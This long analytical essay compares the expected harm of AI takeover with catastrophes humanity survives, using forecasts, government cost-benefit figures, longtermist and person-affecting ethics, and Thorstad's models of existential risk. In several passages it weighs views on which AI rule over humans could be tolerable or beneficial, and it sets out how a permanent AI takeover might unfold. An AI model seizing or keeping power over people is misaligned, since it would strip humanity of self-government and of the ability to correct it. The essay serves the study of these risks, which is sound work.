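| Pair | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Expected deaths from takeover | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2% and 0.1%) | 16 million | 4 million | Catastrophe, by 4 to 1 |
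| Middle (2.5% and 5%) | 21 million | 205 million | Takeover, by 10 to 1 |
| High (10% and 30%) | 82 million | 1.23 billion | Takeover, by 15 to 1 |

In the low pair, catastrophes cause more expected deaths even if a takeover kills everybody, because 0.1% of 8.2 billion is only about 8 million. In the middle pair, catastrophes would have to kill all 8.2 billion people to match the expected deaths from takeover, and then no humans would be left to hold power. The high pair somewhat understates the toll of catastrophes. Its 10% probability of catastrophe comes from Christiano's estimate for events that kill most humans, so the toll should be at least 4.1 billion and the expected deaths at least 410 million, which is still only a third of the figure for takeover.

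The probability of takeover is therefore the input most likely to reverse the result. The catastrophe's death toll also matters a great deal when the two probabilities are similar. For example, if the catastrophe with a 10% chance killed half of humanity instead of a tenth, the break-even probability of takeover would rise from 2% to 10%. The fatality rate of takeovers matters much less, unless it is close to zero.

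The calculation also treats every death as equally bad whenever it happens, which fits poorly with counting only people alive today. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counts years of life instead. With an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, the average person would lose 32.5 years if everyone died tomorrow, a total of 247 billion life-years for the 7.6 billion people then alive. By the same arithmetic, the average person would lose only 2.5 years if everyone died thirty years from now. On this view, forecasts that run to 2100 therefore overstate both harms, especially whichever comes later.

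### What the survivors lose

So far the survivors of a takeover have counted for nothing. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that showing AIs would gain vast power is not enough to show that humans would be disempowered, and that most of the discussion has skipped this step. As Chin and colleagues summarise his account, humans could lose power in three ways:

- *Domination*: AIs actively exercise power over people.
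- *Incapacitation*: AIs undermine people's ability to get the things they want.
- *Disenfranchisement*: AIs, not people, play the main part in deciding humanity's future.

A person could suffer the last of these without noticing much change in daily life. Incapacitation would be worse for most people, since it could mean poverty. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people can keep meaningful influence without supervising every action an AI takes, so relying on AI does not by itself disempower them.

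Some philosophers think domination is a grave harm even under a kind ruler. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a superintelligent AI would make humans its slaves however well it treated them. He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. By this standard, even a pet with a loving owner isn't free. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further and claims that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. It argues that if happiness were enough, there would have been no reason to free a contented slave.

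In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow that domination by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck claims only that, if such an AI were bad for us, the reason would not be our reduced freedom, provided the AI tried to give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere "for the right reasons". This is a reasonable answer to Sparrow, but it does little to show that a takeover would be harmless, because an AI that seized power against its developers' intentions would be unlikely to meet Luck's condition.

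Others count only people's welfare. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* thinks a future in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well is acceptable, and more or less what to expect from AI. He distinguishes this from a future in which humans are permanently poor and oppressed. A commenter on *Quick polls on AGI doom* disagrees, and would call a takeover "doom" even if it were bloodless and human welfare rose rapidly, because it would damage the value of the long-term future. That reason doesn't apply when future people don't count.

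To put these views into the calculation, let f be the share of people a takeover kills and d the harm of permanent disempowerment to each survivor, as a fraction of the harm of death. Then, with 8.2 billion people,

H(T) = 8.2 billion × (f + (1 − f) × d)

A person for whom d is 10% would be indifferent between living under permanent AI rule and taking a 10% chance of dying now to avoid it. The table gives the probability at which the risk of takeover is as bad in expectation as a 10% risk of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

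| Share killed in a takeover | Disempowerment not counted | One tenth as bad as death | Half as bad as death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 89% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The value of d hardly matters if a takeover kills most people, but it decides the comparison if takeovers are mostly bloodless. A takeover that killed 1% of people and did the rest no harm would kill 82 million, so it would have to be certain to match the expected deaths from the 10% risk of the larger disaster. But it would exceed the expected deaths from a 20% risk of a million-death disaster once its probability passed about 0.24%. On a strict welfare view, d could also be negative. If AI rule made each survivor better off by a hundredth of the value of a life, that would roughly cancel out the deaths in this example.

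*When Autonomy Breaks* gives no value for d, because a loss that nothing can compensate for might still be less bad than dying. Most people would probably put d between zero and one, but there is little evidence on where in that range it falls. It would also vary with the kind of disempowerment, and should be higher for people who end up poor than for people who only lose the vote.

How much survivors of a takeover lose also depends on what they would otherwise have had. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that an average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Someone who survives a takeover but lives only another 40 years would then lose about 1,360 years compared with a world in which AI had gone well. Extinction would take all 1,400, so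 on this comparison a takeover that kills no one is 97% as bad as extinction for the people alive now. Compared with a world that never built superintelligence, survivors would lose no years. If the AIs shared their medicine, survivors would lose none on either comparison.

Bostrom draws a conclusion that people worried about takeover will not like. If launching superintelligence brings either 1,400 years or immediate death for everyone, it raises average life expectancy as long as

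(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance of death, which means any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would drop to 33%. This is a simple model of launching now or never, and when Bostrom allows for progress in safety he often recommends a short delay. But he notes that 170,000 people die every day anyway, or about 62 million a year. A person who counts only the living could therefore think takeover the costlier of the two dangers and still accept a considerable risk of it to get the medicine.

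### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on saving living people. Shulman and Thornley apply this method in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* to disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than a tenth of the population. They argue that it justifies spending much more on prevention than governments do now, even if future generations do not matter.

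The calculation starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since such a disaster would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

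Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccine prototypes, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war, and research on AI safety and governance. They think it would cut the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

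1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation out of 330 million.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years brings that down to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share is worth about $517 billion.

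The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even when future people aren't counted. The figures are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With the Department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than twenty times the cost.

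The case depends on how much the package would reduce risk, and their figure for that is only a judgement. They ask the reader to imagine all the worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a disaster in at least one in a thousand. That minimum, 0.1 percentage points, is only slightly above the roughly 0.08 points needed for the package to pay for itself on the cautious figures for living Americans. Their argument about pandemics is firmer because it can rest on disasters that have already happened. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

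This is a strong case for spending more to prevent catastrophes in general, but it does not show how takeover compares with the rest. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures but at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. By the same cautious arithmetic, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a disaster with 5 billion deaths by about one in 65,000. The calculation would leave out a takeover that killed few people. Shulman and Thornley do say that governments should count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, and they apply this to refuges that would help civilisation recover. In principle, a government could get a rough value for d by asking people what they would pay to remain self-governing.

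### Whether existential risk is a priority without future people

The claim that a policy is the best use of money is stronger than the claim that it passes a government's cost-benefit test. The mathematician Timothy Gowers shows why the stronger claim is attractive. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he notes that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation. The same cut in the probability of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would save 820,000. Neither number accounts for how hard the cut would be to achieve.

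Eli Lifland tried to include it in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Several writers there had claimed that existential risk would be a top priority even for someone who ignored future generations. Lifland suspected that this was too convenient, so he estimated what it costs to save one life among people now alive. For AI he assumed that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove 1% of a 10% risk:

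$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375 per life

His other figures were $450 for animal welfare (converted into human lives), $1,000 for preventing engineered pandemics, $1,250 for preventing nuclear war and $4,500 for global health charities. All the figures are so rough that he treats those within a factor of ten, or even a hundred, as approximately equal. He concludes that strongly favoring existential risk reduction may require caring about future people.

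The AI figure assumes that everyone dies, so using Greenblatt's 50% instead would double it to $750 per life. The comparison with nuclear war also seems inconsistent. Lifland says he assumes nuclear risk is as easy to reduce as biological risk, but his nuclear estimate uses $25 billion for a 1% cut, while his pandemic estimate of $1,000 per life implies only about $2.4 billion. At the lower figure, preventing nuclear war would cost about $120 per life. If only people alive today count, preventing a non-takeover catastrophe would then save lives for less money than preventing AI takeover, though the numbers are too uncertain to put much weight on this ranking.

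Several people who replied thought the figures were too favorable to work on existential risk. One argued that the first billion dollars would do a lot of good, but that donors will probably spend tens of billions over the coming decades, and extra money might then achieve 10 to 100 times less. Someone who counts only people alive today could then reasonably prefer to fund mosquito nets. Lifland found this plausible but not obvious, because the AI safety field is so immature that the easy gains may not come first. Another person pointed out that people alive today will gradually die over the century, so reducing risk across the whole century is worth less to them.

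A different commenter doubted that the exercise settled anything. He argued that ordinary people won't consult a table of costs when asked to choose between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. Anyone calculating consistently would also have to answer other awkward questions, such as whether ending all animal suffering should count in favour of extinction. His own concern rested on the intuition that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland replied that people with this intuition should say so when they ask others to work on existential risk, because it is a large part of their reason. That seems right, since the intuition already gives weight to something beyond the people who would die.

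Lifland also replied to Shulman that a donor can help people anywhere in the world, so should compare spending on existential risk with the best alternative rather than with what the US government will pay to save an American. The two positions are compatible. If Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, well below what the government will pay. Worldwide, it would save at least 5 million expected lives at up to $80,000 each, or $16,000 if the cut is 0.5 points. Global health charities would still be cheaper at $4,500 per life, although the best parts of the package would save lives more cheaply than the package as a whole.

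Holden Karnofsky is more willing to prioritise AI without counting vast future populations. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* (Cold Takes), he says the risks are so large and neglected that they would deserve attention even if estimates of how many people they affect were much lower. He is less convinced that this would hold if the risks were very small. His position therefore depends on the probability of takeover, as the break-even calculation does.

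Lifland was also concerned that people who ignore the future would put too many resources into preventing disasters that stop short of extinction. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* traces this point to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. If nearly everyone means 99% and only people alive today count, the deaths of that 99% are 99 times as great a loss as the deaths of the remaining 1%. Parfit argued that losing the last 1% is the greater loss when all generations count equally, because extinction also prevents every later generation.

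## The comparison when future generations count

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two outcomes, but he believed that the difference between the last two was "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second, so extinction would forfeit almost all of it.

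Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. The second group cares little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. Its members could regard a takeover as a terrible loss even if it left everyone content, because people would no longer be building a just society of their own.

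### Four premises

Parfit wrote about extinction, but a takeover need not kill anyone. The argument that takeover costs far more than any disaster humans recover from therefore needs four premises:

1. Future people count as much as present people, and losses to different people add up.
2. There could be vastly more future people than present people, and their lives would be good on the whole.
3. A takeover would forfeit most of the value of those lives.
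4. A disaster that leaves humans in power would forfeit little of it, because the survivors would rebuild.

If all four hold, the harm from a takeover grows with the size of the future, while the harm from a disaster hardly grows. If the future is large enough, takeover has the higher expected cost even if it is very unlikely.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the best-known estimates of the size of the future and defends the view that our impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives per century, there will be 10^14 future lives. If people settle the Milky Way, there could be 10^36, or 10^45 if digital minds are possible. The expected number depends mostly on the largest scenarios. A 1% chance of a trillion lives per century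 for 100 million years raises it from 10^14 to about 10^16. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it. Whether such small chances should carry so much weight is a separate dispute.

Greaves and MacAskill also explain why an AI's rule might last as long as civilisation does. The AI would not age, could copy itself as easily as people copy software now, and could monitor every part of society. Even if its rule were permanent, most of the future's value would not necessarily be lost, because that depends on the AI's goals. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a bad case in which the AI conserves *Homo sapiens* as we conserve giant pandas, in a future otherwise worth almost nothing.

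*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) provides the reason for treating a recoverable disaster as a small loss. Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put safety ahead of settling space quickly, even though delay would forgo many lives. Our local supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10^13 stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and our choices could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since that is 1% of a billion years. By the same reasoning, a war or pandemic that set civilisation back a thousand years would lose only a millionth of a billion-year future.

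Bostrom later proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A pandemic that kills 100 million people can still be part of an OK outcome if humanity recovers. Under the rule, preventing such a pandemic matters only to the extent that doing so lowers existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that the rule makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless.

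### How the ratio grows

Let N be the number of future lives, s the share of their value that a takeover forfeits, and r the share that a disaster forfeits. If the takeover kills half of the people alive and the disaster kills 100 million, then

H(T) = 4.1 billion + s × N

H(C) = 100 million + r × N

The table sets s at 90%, for illustration, and r at zero. It counts one lost future life as equal to one death and gives the disaster a 10% chance.

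| Future lives | H(T) | H(T) / H(C) | Break-even probability of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 billion | 41 | 0.24%, or 1 in 410 |
| 10 billion | 13.1 billion | 131 | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,310 |
| 1 trillion | 904 billion | about 9,000 | 0.0011%, or 1 in 90,000 |
| 10^16 | 9 × 10^15 | 90 million | 1 in 900 million |

At 10 billion lives a century, the second row covers one more century and the third covers 10,000 years. Counting one more century is enough to change the answer for some sceptics. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exchange put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If the chance of takeover is also 0.12%, the disaster has the higher expected cost when future people don't count, but the takeover does when the next 10 billion lives are included.

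The low pair of forecasts, a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills 820 million people and a 0.1% chance of takeover, gives a similar result. The catastrophe no longer has the higher expected cost once the comparison includes about 14 billion future lives, which is less than 150 years' worth. This result doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds. Vast future populations matter mainly to someone who thinks the chance of takeover is far below 0.1%.

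The ratio is also very sensitive to r. If the disaster permanently spoils one ten-thousandth of a future with 10^16 lives, the loss is a trillion lives, 10,000 times the death toll, and the ratio falls from 90 million to about 9,000. As the number of future people, N, grows, the ratio levels off at s/r, and the comparison then depends only on the share of the future that each event would forfeit.

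If a group of humans seized power permanently, r could be almost as large as s. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian state that builds superintelligence first, dominates the world, and uses an AI police force and army to make rebellion impossible.

### The total view and its rivals

The table assumes the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, including that of future people. But that view doesn't guarantee that s is 90%. Greaves and MacAskill note that an AI with almost any large goal would find resources and a big workforce useful, so a takeover could lead to an enormous population, made up mostly of AIs. The loss might be small if those AIs flourished. If they were miserable, the takeover would be worse than extinction, which leaves neither wellbeing nor suffering.

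The total view also makes the result depend on how good a future under human rule would be. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that even Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Some philosophers think that human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting, or that our treatment of animals makes our survival undesirable. We might also treat digital minds as mere tools. Someone who expects the future to be bad on balance will not regret that extinction prevents later generations from existing, but still has a reason to care about takeover. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a long-lasting civilisation would exist with or without a takeover, and that it could be better or worse. A pessimist therefore has to judge whether that civilisation would be worse under AIs or under humans.

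Other reasons for valuing humanity's survival lead to different comparisons between takeover and extinction. Mogensen describes philosophers who want to conserve humanity because it is valuable and already exists. For them, a takeover that kept people alive in something like their present form would preserve at least part of what matters. Others might care mainly about which values govern the future. They could accept descendants completely unlike us if our values had changed for good reasons, but they would consider a takeover by AIs with alien values a near-total loss even if every human survived.

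### Person-affecting views

*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017) tests the person-affecting view with a story in which people discover how to live for a thousand years, but doing so leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. According to the strict version of the view, which Parfit calls narrow, an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one. This version implies that the end of history in the story is no loss, because nobody misses out.

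By the same reasoning, the harm of extinction is only what living people lose. When Bostrom considered this possibility in 2003, he estimated the loss at about 40 years of life for each of six billion people. He thought this would make extinction a very important concern, comparable to ongoing tragedies such as poverty and disease, but not a completely dominating one.

A takeover that people survive seems different, because the survivors' descendants will have to live under it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when a large future population will exist either way, improving its members' lives is good on nearly every plausible view.

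However, a takeover would change who is born, because that depends on small details of parents' lives, and a takeover would change those details everywhere. Within a few generations, nobody alive would have existed without the takeover. If their lives were worth living, it would not have made any of them worse off. The narrow principle therefore allows no objection to the takeover on their behalf, however much better the lives of the other people who would have been born under human rule would have been.

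Parfit thinks this kind of result refutes the principle. He compares it to a cheap energy policy that causes floods and heatwaves, which kill many people centuries later. The policy isn't worse for any of its victims, since they would not have existed without it, but he finds it absurd to conclude that nothing bad has happened.

Greaves and MacAskill prefer a "wide" version of the view. It matches each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compares how well they live, even if they are different people. Suppose a trillion people would have lived under human rule, and a trillion others live under AI rule with a tenth of the wellbeing. The loss is equivalent to 900 billion good lives, as in the table. Extinction leaves nobody to match, so the loss is only the 8.2 billion present lives. With the deaths included, the takeover is about 110 times as bad as extinction.

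However, this version oddly implies that an AI that allowed billions of people to live in poverty would do far more harm than one that allowed hardly any people to exist. If the AIs kept only a million humans in a reserve and had no feelings themselves, there would be very few people to match, and the loss to future generations would almost vanish.

Parfit's own solution avoids this. He argues that being brought into existence with a good life is a benefit, even though never existing would not have been worse for the person. An outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. On this principle, extinction is a huge loss, as it is on the total view.

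### The asymmetry between happy and miserable lives

Many people think it matters more to avoid creating miserable lives than to create happy ones. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, states a strong form of this idea, that we ought to avoid creating additional bad lives but are not required to create additional good ones. If this is right, the loss of happy future generations adds nothing to the cost of either extinction or takeover, but the miserable lives that a takeover might create still count in full.

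Even a small chance of miserable future lives makes a large difference. If a takeover has a 1% chance of leading to a trillion lives, each as bad as an ordinary life is good, the expected harm is equivalent to 10 billion lives. That raises the takeover's harm from 4.1 billion to 14.1 billion lives, or 141 times that of a disaster with 100 million deaths. The right comparison would subtract any miserable lives that human rule would have produced instead, and there could be many. On a simple reading of the asymmetry, a takeover that painlessly ended all sentient life might even be better than human survival, because it would prevent every future bad life, and the absence of future good lives would not count as a loss.

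Parfit rejects the asymmetry in this strong form. He argues that if creating a wretched life can be bad for the person who lives it, even though never existing would not have been better for them, then creating a happy life can be good for someone. He allows that our reasons to avoid harm may be stronger than our reasons to give benefits, but only as a matter of degree. Someone persuaded by this would give lost happy lives reduced weight. At a hundredth of full weight, a trillion of them would count as 10 billion, still enough to put the break-even probability below 0.1%.

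### A limit on how good the future can be

Beckstead argues in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* that the importance of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on whether each additional period of human flourishing is worth less than the last. If it is, value might have an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* supports this idea with a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives. Few people would give up a guarantee of that world for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. On this view, the value of a future is f(total wellbeing), where f always rises but flattens out towards a maximum.

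Suppose the maximum is the value of a trillion good lives. A takeover that destroyed the whole future would then be at most about 10,000 times as bad as the disaster, no matter how many people might have lived. But if a takeover left a tenth of a future with 10^16 good lives, almost no value would be lost, because the remaining 10^15 good lives are far more than enough to reach the maximum. With a low maximum, the comparison therefore depends on whether a takeover would leave anything good at all.

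Such a limit has serious problems. If it applies to the whole universe, the value of what we do today depends on how well ancient societies and distant aliens fared. If there are very many aliens, we can change the total only slightly, and the curve is nearly straight over small changes. A person who accepts the limit would then act much like someone who holds the total view.

A matching limit on how bad things can get is also hard to believe, since a hell ten times larger seems many times worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* calculates that if good is limited but bad is not, human survival would be bad in expectation if the chance of the worst possible future exceeded one in 10^22. Parfit objected in 1984 to a similar view, which limits the value of quantity but not the badness of suffering. For anyone who accepts such a view, the main danger of a takeover is that the AIs would create vast suffering.

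### Extra weight for the present and justice between generations

Some economists discount future wellbeing simply because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their case for longtermism, though nearly all moral philosophers reject it, as did 38% of the economists in one survey of specialists. The comparison with takeover is less fragile. At 10 billion lives a century, about 100 million people are born each year. With a discount of 1% a year, all future generations together count as

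100 million / 0.01 = 10 billion lives

even if humanity lasts forever. That corresponds to the second row of the table, so a takeover would still cost more than the disaster if its probability were above 0.076%. Special concern for our own contemporaries works in a similar way, and Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible degree of it would be strong enough to defeat even their wider argument.

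Justice between generations is harder to express as a discount. Parfit discusses the claim that an act can be wrong only if there is, or will be, someone it has wronged. Extinction would leave no later people to complain, whereas a generation born under AI rule could complain that its ancestors had recklessly given away its freedom. The claim allows for this complaint even if those people would not otherwise have existed.

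But Parfit doubts that complaints of this kind explain what is wrong in such cases. He imagines two women, each of whom has a child who will live happily to 40. One could have had no other kind of child, while the other could have waited two months and had a different child who would live to 80. Both treat their children the same way, yet most people think that only the woman who could have waited did wrong. Her mistake was to have this child when she could have had another with a better life. If he is right, the main objection to a comfortable life under AI rule is also that a better future was possible, so the size of that future matters again.

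A more radical reply is that harms to different people don't simply add up. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of ethical views of this kind. On some of these views, multiplying by N is a mistake, and what matters is how much each individual stands to lose. A young person killed in a pandemic might then have a stronger claim than any one of a trillion people who would live slightly worse under AI rule, though not necessarily a stronger claim than people who would live in misery.

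In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson suspects that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone has greater theoretical drawbacks than accepting it. He thinks critics would do better to dispute its empirical claims. For this comparison, the relevant empirical questions are how long humanity would otherwise last, how much of the future a takeover would destroy, and how fully the world would recover from other disasters.

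## Objections to the claim that takeover always costs more

The harm of a takeover grows with the size of the future it would spoil, so a smaller future narrows the gap between takeover and other disasters. A high risk of extinction makes the future smaller, because a civilisation that faces serious danger every century probably won't last long. People who think extinction is likely often regard preventing it as astronomically important, but the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that their pessimism weakens their case.

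### A future that may be short

Thorstad's simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives each century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. (Here r is a risk per century, not the share of the future that a disaster forfeits.) Every existential catastrophe in the model is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. If humanity survives this century, it gets this century's value for certain, the next century's with probability 1 − r, the one after that with probability (1 − r)², and so on:

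v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

If r is 20%, a future that could in principle last a billion years is worth only five centuries, compared with a thousand centuries if r is 0.1%.

Extinction this century would destroy all of this, so it costs v/r. Now suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. It raises the chance of survival by f × r and is therefore worth

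f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it altogether is worth only one century. A policy that takes one percentage point off the risk is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%, so the pessimist gains less. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that economists reason in a similar way when they discount future benefits because nobody may be around to experience them.

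A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and does no lasting damage might cause a loss of about 0.1v. With r at 20%, extinction is only 50 times as bad. If takeover is as bad as extinction and the disaster has a 10% chance of happening, the break-even probability of takeover is 0.2%. If takeover instead meant losing 90% of a future with 10^16 lives, the break-even probability would be about one in 110 million.

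The expected loss from catastrophe is therefore no longer negligible, but that doesn't make it larger than the expected loss from takeover. In the low pair of forecasts, with a 2% chance of catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of takeover, the expected loss is 0.002v from catastrophe and 0.005v from takeover. Catastrophe has the larger expected loss only if r, the risk of extinction per century, is above 50%. A sceptic who gives takeover a 0.1% chance is also unlikely to believe that r is as high as 20%, and a lower r increases the expected loss from takeover.

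Later centuries may be worth more than this one, which strengthens the case for prevention. If value grew with the square of time, so that the tenth century counted a hundred times as much as the first, extinction at a constant 20% risk per century would mean losing 225v. But assuming a higher risk lowers the value of reducing it, and growth makes this effect larger. Thorstad calculates that with such growth, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 4.5v if the risk per century is 20% and 49,950v if it is 0.2%. Without growth, even a 10% cut in every future century's risk would be worth only five ninths of a century if the risk is 20%.

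### Whether the danger will pass

Many pessimists would reply that the risk won't stay high. On this view, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is living through a "time of perils" because its technology has outrun its wisdom, and the danger will fall to a low level if it gets through the next few centuries. Suppose r is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% ever after. Surviving this century is then worth

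v + 0.8v + 0.8 × 999v ≈ 800v

and extinction is about 8,000 times as bad as the disaster that costs 0.1v. The dangerous period has to be short, however. If it lasted fifty centuries, extinction would cost about 5v again. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

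Thorstad agrees that a short time of perils could restore the case for prevention, but he finds the arguments for expecting one weak. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most twenty times as many people to protect, and the pessimist needs a far bigger change than that. Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at one in 10,000 and the risk from all sources at one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence that had conquered the Earth.

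Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that this model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the risks that most worry pessimists come from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a machine that deflects asteroids from the Earth could send one towards it. Countries may also spend too little on safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

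Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could itself end the dangerous period. Carl Shulman relies partly on it in the comments on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. He expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, because cheap detection and sterilisation would stop pathogens, aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He puts the chance of reaching such a state above 50% and points out that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that it won't happen. The arithmetic supports Shulman. With only a 1% chance that the risk drops to 0.01% after this century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%, extinction costs

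0.01 × 10,000v + 0.99 × 5v ≈ 105v

or about twenty times as much as in the simple model.

Another commenter argues that survival is evidence of safety. A basketball team that wins far more games than forecasters expected was probably better than they thought, not lucky every night. Similarly, a civilisation that is still alive after 79 centuries was probably never in much danger. This is a good reason to expect a longer future, but it doesn't by itself raise the expected cost of extinction. Suppose there are even odds that r is 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. Extinction costs 200 times more in the safer world, where it is also 200 times less likely, so the expected cost is

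0.5 × 20% × 5v + 0.5 × 0.1% × 1,000v = v

This is the same as when r is known. The expected cost rises only if a world that is dangerous now could become safe later.

Another commenter suggests that AI takeover is a one-off risk, unlike pandemics and wars, which can threaten every century. At some point people will create a superhuman AI, which will either wipe them out or not. If it doesn't, a later AI would struggle to do so, because it would face an opponent with a head start.

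David Thorstad might dispute the premise that AI will become so powerful. In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he discusses his case against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that machine intelligence will grow faster and faster until it far exceeds ours. But a reader who shares this doubt should also lower the probability of takeover, since an AI strong enough to rule the world forever could probably also protect it.

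### Errors in published estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reworks several well-known calculations, including Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because the Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives. Bostrom's figure holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the next billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, nearly 100,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. A change that sounds tiny could therefore require an enormous and permanent improvement in safety. The criticism is much weaker if nearly all the danger falls in this century, because preventing extinction now would then secure most of the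 future.

Estimates can also leave out the dangers that a policy does not remove. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. In the most favourable of their three models, which assumes that humanity would otherwise last a million years, the programme saves a year of life for between $0.125 and $5. Thorstad finds that the cost rises to between $50 and $200 if the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% each century. If the programme also reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

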